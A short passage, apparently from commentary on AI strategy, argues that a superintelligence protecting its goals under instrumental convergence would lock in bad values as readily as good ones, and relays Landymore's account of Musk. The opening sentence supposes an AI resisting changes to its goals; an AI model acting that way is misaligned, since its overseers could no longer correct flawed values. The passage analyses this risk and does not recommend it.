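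If a superintelligence protects its goals, as instrumental convergence suggests, good values might last, but bad ones would too. Building superintelligence first is an advantage only for a company that knows how to instil good values. In Landymore's account, Musk did not argue that his company was better at this than its rivals.
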